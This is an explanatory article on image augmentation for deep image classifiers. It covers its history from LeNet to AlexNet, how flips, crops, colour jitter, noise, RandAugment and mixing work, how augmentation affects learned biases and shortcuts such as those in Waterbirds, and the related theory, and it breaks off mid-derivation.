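# Image augmentation for deep networks and its effect on learned biases

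## What is image augmentation, and what is a learned bias?

Image augmentation is a technique for training neural networks that recognise images. During training, a program randomly alters each picture, for instance by cropping it, mirroring it or shifting its colours, but keeps its label, so a cropped photograph of a gull is still labelled "gull". Researchers have trained networks on altered images since at least the 1990s, and the technique has been standard for training image classifiers since 2012. Most people use it to improve accuracy on new images, but it also affects which properties of an image a network relies on, and so influences the biases the network learns.

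### How an image classifier learns

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. It takes a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, and outputs a probability for every class on a fixed list. Training it requires a set of images that people have labeled with the correct class.

A loss function measures how wrong the network is on one image. The usual choice for classification is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A network that puts 90% on "gull" for a picture of a gull has a loss of about 0.11; one that puts 10% there has a loss of about 2.3. Training looks for weights θ that make the average loss over all n training images small:

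L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, f_θ the network and ℓ the loss. The training program takes a small batch of images, works out how the loss would respond to a slight change in each weight, and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers it. Then it takes the next batch. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and training usually takes many.

The formula rewards right answers regardless of how the network reaches them. If one set of weights responds to the bird and another to the water behind it, and both give the same average loss, the formula rates them equally. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the problem, traces much of it to training networks on images and labels without specifying which features make a bird a waterbird.

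The design of the network settles much of what the formula leaves open. For a long time the dominant design was the convolutional network. *Learning Algorithms for Classification* (LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, 1995) explains the reasoning behind it. A feature detector that is useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful elsewhere, so the designer forces detectors at different positions to share the same weights. In effect, one small detector slides across the image and records its response at each position, producing a map of where the feature occurs. Further layers combine these maps into detectors for larger and more complex patterns. Layers in between average neighbouring responses and lower the resolution, so that the exact position of a feature matters less and less.

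A function f is *invariant* to a transformation t if its output stays the same when t changes the input: f(t(x)) = f(x). It is *equivariant* if its output changes in a predictable way: f(t(x)) = t′(f(x)), where t′ is the matching change to the output. A sliding detector is equivariant to shifts because moving the gull ten pixels to the right also moves the responses on the map ten pixels to the right, apart from effects at the border. A classifier should be invariant to the same shift, since the answer is "gull" either way. The averaging layers bring a convolutional network part of the way from equivariance to invariance.

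The vision transformer, a design from 2020, has less of this knowledge built in. It cuts the image into square patches, commonly 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a list of numbers with a code for its position. Every layer updates each patch with a weighted mixture of information from all the other patches, with weights computed from the patches' contents. Distant parts of the image can therefore influence each other from the first layer, but the network has to learn from its training images more of what a convolutional network has built in.

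Most experiments on augmentation use ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators assembled. "Training on ImageNet" generally means training on the subset from its annual competition, which has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes.

### Where augmentation enters

Augmentation changes one step of the procedure. Each time the program fetches an image xᵢ for a batch, it draws a random transformation t and gives the network t(xᵢ) instead of xᵢ. The label yᵢ stays the same, and everything after that (loss, weight changes, next batch) runs as before. Because the program draws a new transformation for each photograph in every epoch, a network trained for 90 epochs sees up to 90 different versions of each photograph and may never receive the original.

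Image augmentation depends on the assumption that the transformation is *label-preserving*, meaning that the image's correct label stays correct afterwards. Whoever sets up the training makes that judgement, and the program cannot check it.

The textbook chapter *Image Augmentation*, from Dive into Deep Learning, gives two reasons for augmenting images. Altered copies enlarge the training set, and random changes make a model rely less on the attributes that vary. For example, crops that put the object in different places reduce dependence on position, and colour changes reduce sensitivity to colour. Programmers normally leave out the random operations when the trained network makes predictions, so that the same image always gets the same answer.

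### From distorted digits to AlexNet

In early work on handwriting at AT&T Bell Laboratories, LeCun and colleagues trained their convolutional network LeNet 5 on handwritten digits and on copies with small random shifts, scalings, rotations and skews. Another of their classifiers needed far more examples than they had, so they generated unlimited distorted digits for it and also varied the thickness of the lines. They saw choosing distortions as a way to build knowledge about characters into training.

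The group later measured the effect on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test digits. Adding 540,000 distorted digits to the training set lowered the test error of LeNet-5, a convolutional network, from 0.95% to 0.8%. That is a difference of 15 digits, and the group put the uncertainty of its error rates at about 0.1 percentage points. A simpler network with 300 hidden units and no shared weights improved more with distorted data, from 4.7% to 3.6%. The architecture mattered more than the distortions on this task, since LeNet-5 trained without them still had a much lower error.

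In *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003), Simard, Steinkraus and Platt ranked getting a large training set as the most important practice. They enlarged theirs with a new kind of distortion, elastic deformation, which moves neighbouring pixels in slightly different directions to imitate the uncontrolled oscillations of a writer's hand muscles.

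Up to this point, the altered copies could be made once and stored. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010) instead made new deformations of the entire training set at the start of every epoch. Most digits could be rotated or slanted by up to 15 degrees, but the 1 and the 7 only by up to 7.5, because they look alike and a larger change might turn one into the other. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) described training on deformed digits that the program generated continually. This left the undeformed originals free for validation, the checks on progress during training.

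Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton extended the method to photographs with AlexNet, a convolutional network of eight layers and 60 million weights. They built it at the University of Toronto and won the ImageNet competition with it in 2012. Their augmentation had two random parts, which ordinary processors computed while the graphics cards trained the network.

The first part was geometric. They scaled each photograph so that its shorter side was 256 pixels and kept the central 256-by-256 square. They then cut a 224-by-224 patch from a random position in that square and mirrored it left to right half the time. Each photograph yields 2,048 possible inputs, from roughly 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions and two mirror versions, though neighbouring inputs are nearly identical.

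The other part changed colour. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton computed the three principal components of the red, green and blue values of the training set's pixels. These are the directions in colour space along which the pixels vary, ordered by how much they vary. Each time an image was used, the program drew three random numbers from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, multiplied each by the variance along its direction, and added the resulting colour shift equally to every pixel. The largest shifts were therefore along the directions in which natural photographs already differ most. The shifts were meant to imitate changes in the brightness and colour of the light, which do not alter what an object is.

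Unusually, AlexNet also augmented images at test time, though not randomly. The program took five patches from each test image, one from each corner and one from the centre, added their mirror images, and averaged the network's probabilities over all ten.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) reported that colour shifts lowered the top-1 error (the share of images on which the network's first choice is wrong) by more than one percentage point. Averaging the network's predictions over ten patches of each test image lowered it from 39.0% to 37.5% on the competition's 2010 data. The paper gave no figure for random crops and flips, but reported that without them the network overfitted (did well on its training images and much worse on new ones) so badly that it would have had to be much smaller. The winning entry, an average of seven networks, had a top-5 error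 of 15.3%, meaning that the correct class was missing from its five most probable answers on that share of test images. The runner-up's error was more than ten points higher. These figures don't show how much of that lead came from augmentation.

### Three meanings of "bias"

"Bias" has so many uses in machine learning that *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls it difficult to define exactly. Research on augmentation uses the word in three senses, and a change that reduces bias in one sense may not affect it in another, or may even increase it. All three senses involve *cues*. A cue is any property of an image that a network can use to predict the label.

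In one sense, a bias is a preference for one kind of cue over another when both are available. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows a picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin texture. People call it a cat, but standard networks classify it as an elephant. Such a preference need not reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs, where cats have fur. The related term *inductive bias* covers all the assumptions that a model brings to the data, including its architecture, and every learner needs some.

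Bias can also mean uneven accuracy, where a network does well on average but badly on some classes or groups of people. Geirhos and colleagues cite face recognition systems with high error rates on faces from minority groups. The term applies whatever the cause. A group may be rare in the training set, its images may be harder to recognize, or the augmentation may suit it less well than it suits other groups.

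The remaining sense is reliance on a *spurious correlation*, a link between a cue and the label that holds in the training data but may not hold when the network is used. Cows mostly stand on grass in photographs, so a network can label most of them correctly by detecting grass, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues describe a more troubling case, a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from the hospitals it had trained on and surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

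In their simplest example, they trained a small network without shared weights to tell stars from moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned location and ignored shape. The first test could not have revealed this, since its images contained the same correlation as the training set. They note that a convolutional network's design would have prevented it from relying on location. Augmenting the training images by shifting the shapes to random places should also prevent this, since location would then carry no information about the label. But the moons are also smaller than the stars, so a network could still separate them by counting white pixels, and shifting would not change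 that.

### Waterbirds

For controlled experiments, researchers need data in which they know the spurious cue and its strength. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built such a dataset, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs from an existing collection of bird species and pasted each one onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). They labeled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background.

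| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The bird's shape and plumage are the *core cue*, because they belong to the thing the label names, and the background is the spurious cue. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that this division depends on the task. For someone who wants to classify habitats, the background is the core cue and the bird is the spurious one. A spurious correlation can reflect a real pattern, since waterbirds do spend more time on water. It can also come purely from how someone gathered the images, as it would if a photographer's signature appeared only on the pictures of waterbirds. In either case the correlation is a property of the data, and it becomes a *shortcut* when a trained network relies on it.

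Average accuracy is a poor way to detect shortcuts. A rule that classifies birds by background alone gets 95% of the training images right, but it is wrong on every landbird over water and every waterbird over land. Sagawa and colleagues therefore divide the images into four groups, one for each combination of label and background. They report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy in any group, which is zero for the background rule.

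Only 56 training images show a waterbird on land, so a test set with the same proportions would contain too few of them for a reliable estimate of accuracy. Because Sagawa and colleagues made the images themselves, they could place half of each class on each background in the test set. They weighted the four groups by their shares of the training set to compute an average accuracy for data like the training data. A standard convolutional network trained to minimise average loss reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% accuracy in its worst group.

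## How do the standard transformations alter an image?

Geometric transformations move an image's pixels, photometric transformations change their values, and most training programs combine the two. Whether augmentation weakens a cue that a network has learned depends on what each transformation changes. For example, a network trained on Waterbirds can recognise the lake behind a gull by its colour, its ripples or the line of the far shore. Mirroring the image keeps the lake's colour, while shifting the hues changes the colour but keeps the ripples.

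Programmers seldom write these operations themselves, and many use torchvision, the image library of PyTorch, an open-source framework for building neural networks. The classification example in PyTorch's *Transforming images, videos, boxes and more* has four steps. It crops a random part of the image and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels, flips it horizontally with probability one half, converts the pixel values from the range 0–255 to 0–1, and normalises them. Normalising subtracts a fixed mean from each colour channel and divides the result by a fixed standard deviation. Only the crop and the flip are random, so only they count as augmentation.

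In the formulas below, I(x, y) is the value of the pixel in column x and row y of an image W pixels wide and H pixels high. Row numbers start at the top.

### Flips, rotations and other coordinate maps

A horizontal flip needs a single random draw, which decides whether the program mirrors the picture. If it does, the new picture is

I′(x, y) = I(W − 1 − x, y)

Horizontal and vertical flips move pixels without changing their values. In an image W pixels wide and H pixels high, a horizontal flip replaces x with W − 1 − x, and a vertical flip replaces y with H − 1 − y. Vertical flips suit satellite and microscope images, which have no fixed top, better than ordinary photographs, where the sky is nearly always above the ground. Neither flip preserves labels for writing, since a horizontal flip turns b into d and a vertical flip turns b into p.

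Rotation, scaling and shifting share one formula. The program draws an angle θ, a scale factor s and a shift (t_x, t_y), usually with equal probability for every value in a range that the programmer has set. If (c_x, c_y) is the centre of the picture, the point (x, y) moves to

x′ = c_x + t_x + s[(x − c_x) cos θ − (y − c_y) sin θ]

y′ = c_y + t_y + s[(x − c_x) sin θ + (y − c_y) cos θ]

Because rows count downwards, a positive θ turns the picture clockwise. Used directly, the formula would send most pixels to points between the positions of the new grid and leave some positions empty. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.functional* therefore inverts it. For each pixel (x′, y′) of the new picture, the program computes the point in the old picture that its content comes from:

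x = c_x + (1/s)[(x′ − c_x − t_x) cos θ + (y′ − c_y − t_y) sin θ]

y = c_y + (1/s)[−(x′ − c_x − t_x) sin θ + (y′ − c_y − t_y) cos θ]

Take a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and a rotation of 30 degrees around the point (112, 112). The new pixel at (200, 112) gets its content from the old point (188.2, 68). There is no column 188.2, so the program has to interpolate. *Nearest-neighbour* interpolation copies the closest pixel, here the one in column 188. *Bilinear* interpolation takes a weighted average of the four pixels around the point. If the point lies a fraction a to the right of column i and a fraction b below row j, its value is

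(1 − a)(1 − b) I(i, j) + a(1 − b) I(i+1, j) + (1 − a)b I(i, j+1) + ab I(i+1, j+1)

In the example, this comes to 79% of the pixel in column 188 and 21% of the pixel in column 189. Copying the nearest pixel leaves jagged edges and averaging blurs the picture slightly, so even a purely geometric transformation alters fine detail. Torchvision defaults to nearest-neighbour interpolation for rotation and bilinear for resizing.

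Another difficulty is that the source of the new top left pixel lies at about (−41, 71), outside the old picture. Torchvision paints such pixels black unless the programmer chooses another colour. When a program adds a border before cropping or shifting, it can fill the border in one of four ways. The table shows what each does to a row of pixels with the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and a two-pixel border on each side.

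| Filling | Result |
|---|---|
| Constant (here 0) | 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 0, 0 |
| Edge | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4 |
| Reflect | 3, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 |
| Symmetric | 2, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3 |

Rotating an image leaves empty corners, and all four ways of filling them add content that the camera did not record. Black corners carry no information about the label as long as the program rotates every class in the same way.

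Libraries differ in these details and in how often they apply a transformation. According to Kornia's *2D geometric transforms*, Kornia, another image library for PyTorch, applies its random rotation, scaling and shift to each picture with a default probability of 0.5, whereas torchvision applies its version to every picture. In *From JPEG to CUDA Batch*, Iglovikov (2026) compared the speed of eight systems that prepare images for training. He matched their settings as far as the libraries allowed, but warned that the resulting pixels can still differ because crop positions, padding, interpolation and arithmetic vary. So even if two papers report the same rotation range, their models may have been trained on slightly different images.

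Some less common maps bend the picture further. A shear slants it by moving each row sideways in proportion to its distance from a fixed row. A perspective transformation imitates a tilted camera and sends (x, y) to

((ax + by + c)/(gx + hy + 1), (dx + ey + f)/(gx + hy + 1))

where the eight numbers a to h follow from where the programmer, or a random draw, puts the four corners. The elastic deformation that Simard, Steinkraus and Platt used on handwriting draws a random displacement for every pixel and smooths these displacements, so that neighbouring pixels move almost together. One setting controls how far they move and another how smooth the movement is.

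### The random resized crop

AlexNet cut all its patches to the same size. The *random resized crop* also varies how much of the picture remains, and it has become the standard crop for training on photographs. Many papers call it the Inception crop, after the network for which Google researchers proposed it in 2015. PyTorch's *RandomResizedCrop* has default limits of 8% and 100% for the share of the area that a crop keeps, and of 3/4 and 4/3 for its aspect ratio, the width divided by the height. Chou (2026), in *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop*, sets out the algorithm, which with these defaults runs as follows:

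1. Draw an area A with equal probability for every value from 0.08·H·W to H·W.
2. Draw the logarithm of the aspect ratio r with equal probability for every value from log(3/4) to log(4/3). The logarithm makes tall and wide crops equally likely.
3. Compute the width w = √(A·r) and the height h = √(A/r).
4. If this rectangle fits inside the picture, put it at a random position and go to step 6. If it doesn't, start again from step 1, up to ten times.
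5. After ten failures, take the largest central rectangle with a permitted aspect ratio.
6. Resize the rectangle to 224 by 224 pixels with bilinear interpolation.

Step 5 rarely matters. Chou counted about 14,000 such failures in ten million calls, using a minimum crop area of 5% and images twice as wide as they were high.

In a photograph of 500 by 375 pixels, a crop with the minimum area of 8% keeps 15,000 of the 187,500 pixels. If the crop is square, it is about 122 pixels wide, and the program enlarges each side about 1.8 times to reach 224 pixels. In another epoch, the crop may be the whole photograph, which the program shrinks to the same size. A gull inside both crops comes out about four times as wide and three times as tall in the first as in the second. Resizing can also change proportions. When a crop a third wider than it is high becomes a square, everything in it becomes a quarter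 narrower relative to its height.

Under the default limits, about 18% of crops keep less than a quarter of the image, not counting rejected rectangles. Some of these crops miss the labeled object, such as a bird, which can affect accuracy on individual classes. All of them magnify surfaces, which may affect how much the network relies on texture.

The 8% minimum comes from the Inception paper. A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Is transforms.RandomResizedCrop used for Data Augmentation?* quotes its recommendation to use patches with areas spread evenly between 8% and 100% of the image. The questioner had used the same transform with a minimum of 70%, which makes the augmentation far weaker.

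Chou found a larger discrepancy in TensorFlow, Google's framework for neural networks. He was trying to reproduce a published result in PyTorch, but his training loss didn't match the original code's because the crops were sampled differently. TensorFlow's standard version first draws the aspect ratio r, then draws the crop's height h uniformly from the permitted values. The area is r·h², so small areas are more likely than large ones. The probability density of an area A is proportional to 1/√A, whereas in PyTorch it is constant.

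The effect is easy to compute if one ignores rejected crops. With a minimum crop area of 5%, TensorFlow's default, the share of crops that keep less than a quarter of the image is

- in TensorFlow, (√0.25 − √0.05)/(1 − √0.05) ≈ 36%
- in PyTorch, (0.25 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05) ≈ 21%

According to Chou, the TensorFlow code had been essentially unchanged for nine years, and much published research on vision transformers relies on it. He advises caution when comparing results across the two frameworks, even when both papers report an Inception crop.

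### Brightness, contrast, saturation and hue

The usual colour changes are simpler than they look. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.v2.functional._color*, brightness, contrast and saturation all blend the picture with a duller version of itself:

I′ = f·I + (1 − f)·D

Adjustments to brightness, contrast and saturation each blend the image with a dull version of it, D. For brightness, D is black. For contrast, D is a uniform grey at the image's average grey level m. For saturation, D is a greyscale copy in which each pixel has its own grey level g = 0.2989R + 0.587G + 0.114B. A factor f of 1 leaves the image unchanged, and a factor of 0 gives D. Factors above 1 move the image away from D, making it brighter, higher in contrast or more colourful. The program then clips values to the range from 0 to the maximum.

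To change an image's hue, the program converts each pixel from red, green and blue into hue, saturation and value. Hue is a position on a colour circle, given as a number from 0 to 1. The program adds the same shift to every pixel's hue, wrapping around at 1, and converts the pixels back to red, green and blue. A shift of 0.5 in either direction turns every colour into its complement.

For an orange pixel with the values (200, 120, 40), in a picture with an average grey level of 110, the four operations give these results:

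| Operation | Setting | New pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | f = 1.4 | (255, 168, 56) |
| Contrast | f = 0.5 | (155, 115, 75) |
| Saturation | f = 0.5 | (167, 127, 87) |
| Hue | δ = 0.5 | (40, 120, 200) |

In the brightness row, red would have become 280 but is cut off at 255, so the pixel's colour shifts slightly towards yellow. All red values from 183 upwards end up at 255, and any detail among them disappears.

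Programs usually apply these changes as a group called *colour jitter*. In PyTorch's *ColorJitter*, a brightness strength of 0.4 means that f is drawn uniformly between 0.6 and 1.4. Contrast and saturation work the same way, while the hue shift comes from a range of at most −0.5 to 0.5. All four strengths are 0 by default, so readers can learn very little about how the images were altered from a paper that mentions colour jitter without numbers.

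Colour jitter draws one random value per operation for each picture and applies it to every pixel. A hue shift, for example, moves the yellow of a gull's beak and the blue of the lake by the same angle on the colour wheel, so the two colours stay equally far apart. Colour jitter therefore makes absolute colour an unreliable cue but largely preserves colour differences within a picture. Converting the picture to black and white removes hue and saturation, leaving only differences in lightness. Torchvision's random greyscale transform does this with a probability of 0.1 by default.

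### Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur

Colour jitter takes four random numbers per picture. Gaussian noise takes one for every pixel and channel, which makes 150,528 for an input of 224 by 224 pixels:

I′(x, y) = I(x, y) + ε(x, y), with ε drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

PyTorch's *GaussianNoise* adds independent random noise to each pixel value and clips the results to the valid range. The default standard deviation is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 on a scale from 0 to 255. The noise nearly cancels out over larger areas, so the average over a patch of 10 by 10 pixels moves by only about 0.01. Noise therefore obscures small differences between neighbouring pixels, such as the barbs of a feather, while the outline of the bird stays clear.

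Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the square of pixels around it. A neighbour i columns and j rows away has the weight

G(i, j) = exp(−(i² + j²)/(2σ²)) / Z

where Z makes all the weights add up to 1. The programmer sets the size of the square, which must be an odd number of pixels, and the program draws σ for each picture. In PyTorch's *GaussianBlur* the default range for σ is 0.1 to 2.0. At 0.1 the neighbours have practically no weight and the picture stays as it was. At 2.0, in a square of 5 by 5 pixels, the central pixel contributes only about 6% of its own new value. At the border, torchvision supplies the missing neighbours by reflecting the picture.

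Blur and noise both obscure fine detail. Blur smooths out the differences between neighbouring pixels, while noise adds random differences on top of them.

### RandAugment and TrivialAugment

There are a dozen operations, each with its own range, so someone has to choose which to use and how strongly to apply them. AutoAugment, an early method for making this choice, used a computer search to find combinations that worked well on a particular dataset. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.v2._auto_augment* contains three of the resulting lists, each with 25 pairs of operations. For each image, the program picks one pair at random and applies each operation in that pair with a listed probability and strength.

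The lists of transformation pairs vary with the subject of the photographs. In the list for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, 14 of the 25 pairs include a shear, which imitates slanted digits. Only one pair in the ImageNet list includes a shear, and most of the operations there change colours or grey levels.

*RandAugment* skips the search. The program picks two operations from a list of 14, with equal probability and repetition allowed, and applies them one after the other. Both have the same strength, which is 9 by default on a scale from 0 to 30. If an operation has a direction, such as left or right, the program picks the direction at random. The programmer tunes only the number of operations and their strength.

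*TrivialAugment* has no settings to tune. It applies one randomly chosen operation to each image, at a random strength. Some of its ranges are much wider than RandAugment's, which rotates by at most 30 degrees and shears by at most 0.3. Its range for shifts is narrower than RandAugment's, which can move a 224-pixel image by up to about 101 pixels.

| Operation | RandAugment, default strength | TrivialAugment, range |
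|---|---|---|
| Rotate | 9° either way | up to 135° either way |
| Shear, horizontal or vertical | 0.09 pixels per pixel of distance | up to 0.99 |
| Shift, horizontal or vertical | 30 pixels in a 224-pixel image | up to 32 pixels |
| Brightness, contrast, saturation, sharpness | factor 0.73 or 1.27 | factor 0.01 to 1.99 |
| Posterise (keep fewer bits per channel) | 7 of 8 bits | 8 down to 2 bits |
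| Solarise (invert all values above a threshold) | threshold at 70% of the maximum | threshold from 100% to 0% |

The set also includes three operations without a strength setting. Autocontrast stretches each channel until its darkest value is black and its lightest is at the maximum. Equalise redistributes the values so that all levels occur about equally often. Identity leaves the image unchanged. The sharpness operation in the table also blends the image, using a slightly blurred copy.

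TrivialAugment's ranges rely on an image's label staying correct even after a large transformation. A photograph of a gull rotated by 135 degrees still shows a gull, but a 6 rotated that far starts to look like a 9.

Chou found that the paper that introduced RandAugment describes 14 operations, while the code it links to has 16. The code leaves out identity and adds inverting the colours, blanking out a square, and a variant of solarising. It also miscalculates the average grey level in its contrast operation, so the operation tends to brighten or darken the image instead of changing its contrast.

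### Erasing and mixing

A few widely used methods cover parts of a picture or combine several pictures:

- *Cutout* blanks out a square at a random position in the picture.
- *Mixup* averages two training pictures pixel by pixel, with random weights λ and 1 − λ, and averages their labels with the same weights.
- *CutMix* pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to the areas.
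- *AugMix* sends copies of one picture through several short random chains of operations and blends the results with each other and with the original.

Torchvision's random erasing, which is related to Cutout, blanks out a rectangle. In Iglovikov's benchmark, the rectangle covers 2% to 33% of the image. Torchvision's AugMix uses three chains of one to three operations each by default.

Mixup and CutMix are the only transformations in this section that change the label. An image that is 70% gull and 30% sparrow has the target "70% gull, 30% sparrow", and the network's loss is lowest when its predicted probabilities match those shares.

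### Current recipes and the strength of the crop

Training recipes from 2025 and 2026 still use the random resized crop. Chou lists MobileNetV4, a 2025 family of networks for phones, among the convolutional networks that use it. His own 2026 recipe, for a small vision transformer with 22 million weights, combines the crop with RandAugment and Mixup. It follows a 2022 recipe by Lucas Beyer and colleagues with few changes.

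Chou varied the crop. He trained 522 networks on ImageNet, three for each combination of settings, for 30, 60, 90, 150 or 300 epochs. For 180 of them, he used either PyTorch's or TensorFlow's crop, with six values of the minimum crop area. The table gives the average percentage accuracy with PyTorch's crop.

| Epochs | Minimum 2.5% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 67.08 | 67.35 | 68.26 | 68.74 | 69.26 | 69.67 |
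| 60 | 74.35 | 74.77 | 74.86 | 75.08 | 75.20 | 75.55 |
| 90 | 76.81 | 76.92 | 77.21 | 77.21 | 77.35 | 77.16 |
| 150 | 78.58 | 78.64 | 78.75 | 78.70 | 78.51 | 78.43 |
| 300 | 79.80 | 79.73 | 79.62 | 79.18 | 79.13 | 78.86 |

Stronger cropping works better with longer training. After 30 epochs, the weakest crop in the table is best and beats the strongest by 2.6 points. After 300 epochs, the order is reversed, and the strongest crop beats the weakest by 0.9 points. Both gaps are much larger than the variation between networks trained with identical settings, but many of the differences at 90 and 150 epochs are too small to distinguish from that variation. The choice of crop matters far less than the length of training, since training longer adds about nine points even with the weakest crop.

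Chou repeated part of the experiment with Scion, a different method for computing the weight changes, and the best minimum crop area was again lower for longer training. But at 300 epochs, the gain over a minimum of 5% was only 0.13 points, which is within the variation between runs. He used only one architecture and one dataset, so the best values in the table may not carry over to others.

He tentatively suggests that stronger crops may delay the point at which a network starts to memorise its training images. A network that reaches this point too early stops improving on new images, while one that hasn't reached it by the end of training has learned too little. He did not test this explanation directly. Whatever the cause, the result complicates research on biases, because an experiment that compares weak and strong crops at a single training length may favour one of them only because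 it suits that length.

TensorFlow's crop, which produces more small pieces than PyTorch's, did worse in short training. With a minimum crop size of 5%, it reached 65.55% accuracy after 30 epochs, compared with 67.35% for PyTorch's. After 300 epochs the two were nearly equal, at 79.75% and 79.73%.

Chou also drew crop areas from uneven distributions that favoured either small or large crops, to find out what makes a crop strong. Adding more crops near a fixed minimum of 25% never helped, and after 30 epochs it lowered accuracy from 69.67% to as low as 67.31%. Keeping a minimum of 5% but making small crops rare gave about the same accuracy as PyTorch's ordinary crop with a minimum between 20% and 25%. In both cases, the smallest 5% or so of the crops kept less than about 27% of the image. Chou concludes that these smallest crops determine the strength of the augmentation, so the average crop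 size is a poor measure of it.

He had also expected the choice of crop to affect how much of an image a trained network responds to. For each of the 50,000 validation images, he computed how much a small change in each pixel would raise the score of the correct class, and how widely these sensitivities spread across the image. The spread did not correlate with the distribution of crop sizes. It shrank with longer training, and two other ways of locating the influential regions gave the same result. These measures describe how concentrated a network's response is, so a network that responds only to the lake can score the same as one that responds only to the bird.

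## How does training on altered images change what a network computes?

Augmentation leaves the network's design alone and changes the quantity that training minimises. Because the transformation t is random, training minimises an average over transformations as well as over images:

L_aug(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ E_t[ℓ(f_θ(t(xᵢ)), yᵢ)]

E_t is the average over random draws of t. No program computes it exactly, but the weight change from a single draw is correct on average, and the errors largely cancel over many steps.

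Because the formula averages losses rather than outputs, a network can have a low L_aug and still give slightly different probabilities for a photograph and its mirror image. The objective therefore favours invariance but does not guarantee it.

*The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) distinguishes two main theoretical approaches to this objective. One treats augmentation as averaging over the symmetries of the data, which fits flips. The other treats it as regularisation, an extra penalty on some property of the learned function, which fits Gaussian noise.

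### Averaging over a symmetry

A set of transformations is a *group* if it contains the identity, the combination of any two members, and the inverse of each member. The horizontal flip and the identity form a group. Random crops don't form a group, because nothing can restore the pixels that a crop discards.

Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, begin with data that have an exact symmetry. For flips, this means that a photograph and its mirror image are equally likely to occur with a given label. Let q(x) be anything computed from an image, such as the loss or its gradient, and let q̄(x) be the average of q(g(x)) over all transformations g in the group. Then q̄ has the same mean as q over all images, and the variance splits into two parts:

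Var q(X) = Var q̄(X) + E_X[Var_g q(g(X))]

The last term is never negative, so the variance of q̄ is at most that of q. Training estimates the average gradient from a limited set of photographs, and a lower variance makes this estimate depend less on which photographs are in the set.

Suppose someone measures 100 unknown numbers once each, with noise of variance 1, and knows that the true list reads the same backwards. The first and last measurements then estimate the same number, and averaging them halves the error variance. Chen and colleagues simulated this case, and the mean squared error per number fell from about 1 to about 0.5. Larger groups of symmetries can reduce the error more. In a linear regression with p uncorrelated inputs whose order doesn't matter, averaging the fitted weights over all orderings divides the error by p.

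Most symmetries of photographs are only approximate, so averaging over transformed images also shifts the mean, which adds error. Chen and colleagues bound this error by the Wasserstein distance, the minimum average distance that probability must be moved to turn the distribution of original images into that of the transformed ones. Augmentation helps if the fall in variance outweighs the shift. Rotating handwritten digits by five degrees hardly changes their distribution, but rotating them by 180 degrees changes it greatly.

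*Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) proves that, for linear networks with squared loss, training on images altered by every transformation in a group has the same best solution as building the symmetry into the network. The theorem does not cover a nonlinear network trained on a random sample of transformations and stopped before it reaches the optimum.

Augmenting with an exact symmetry of the data does not weaken a spurious correlation. The mean loss stays the same for every choice of weights, so the best weights for unlimited data don't change either. A flipped image of a gull over a lake still shows a gull over a lake, so 95% of the birds in Waterbirds still appear on the matching background. The lower variance may even help a network learn that correlation from fewer images.

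A transformation can weaken the correlation only if it preserves the correct label and changes the distribution of the training images. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (2025) requires only that the true rule linking inputs to outcomes be invariant to the transformation. It uses augmentation to reduce the bias from hidden confounders, unrecorded causes that influence both the input and the outcome.

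### Noise as a penalty on sensitivity

The effect of noise is easiest to derive for a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the results: f(x) = w·x. Let the loss be (w·x − y)², and add to each input value independent noise ε with mean 0 and variance σ². The average loss is

E[(w·(x + ε) − y)²] = (w·x − y)² + 2(w·x − y) E[w·ε] + E[(w·ε)²]

The middle term is zero because the noise averages to zero. In the last term, products of different noise values also average to zero, which leaves σ² times the sum of the squared weights:

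E[(w·(x + ε) − y)²] = (w·x − y)² + σ²‖w‖²

For a linear model with squared loss and any noise strength, training on noisy inputs is exactly the same as training on clean inputs with a penalty equal to the noise variance times the squared length of the weights. Statisticians call training with this penalty ridge regression, a case of Tikhonov regularisation.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extended it to neural networks. If the noise is small, a Taylor expansion of f(x + ε) gives an average loss of approximately

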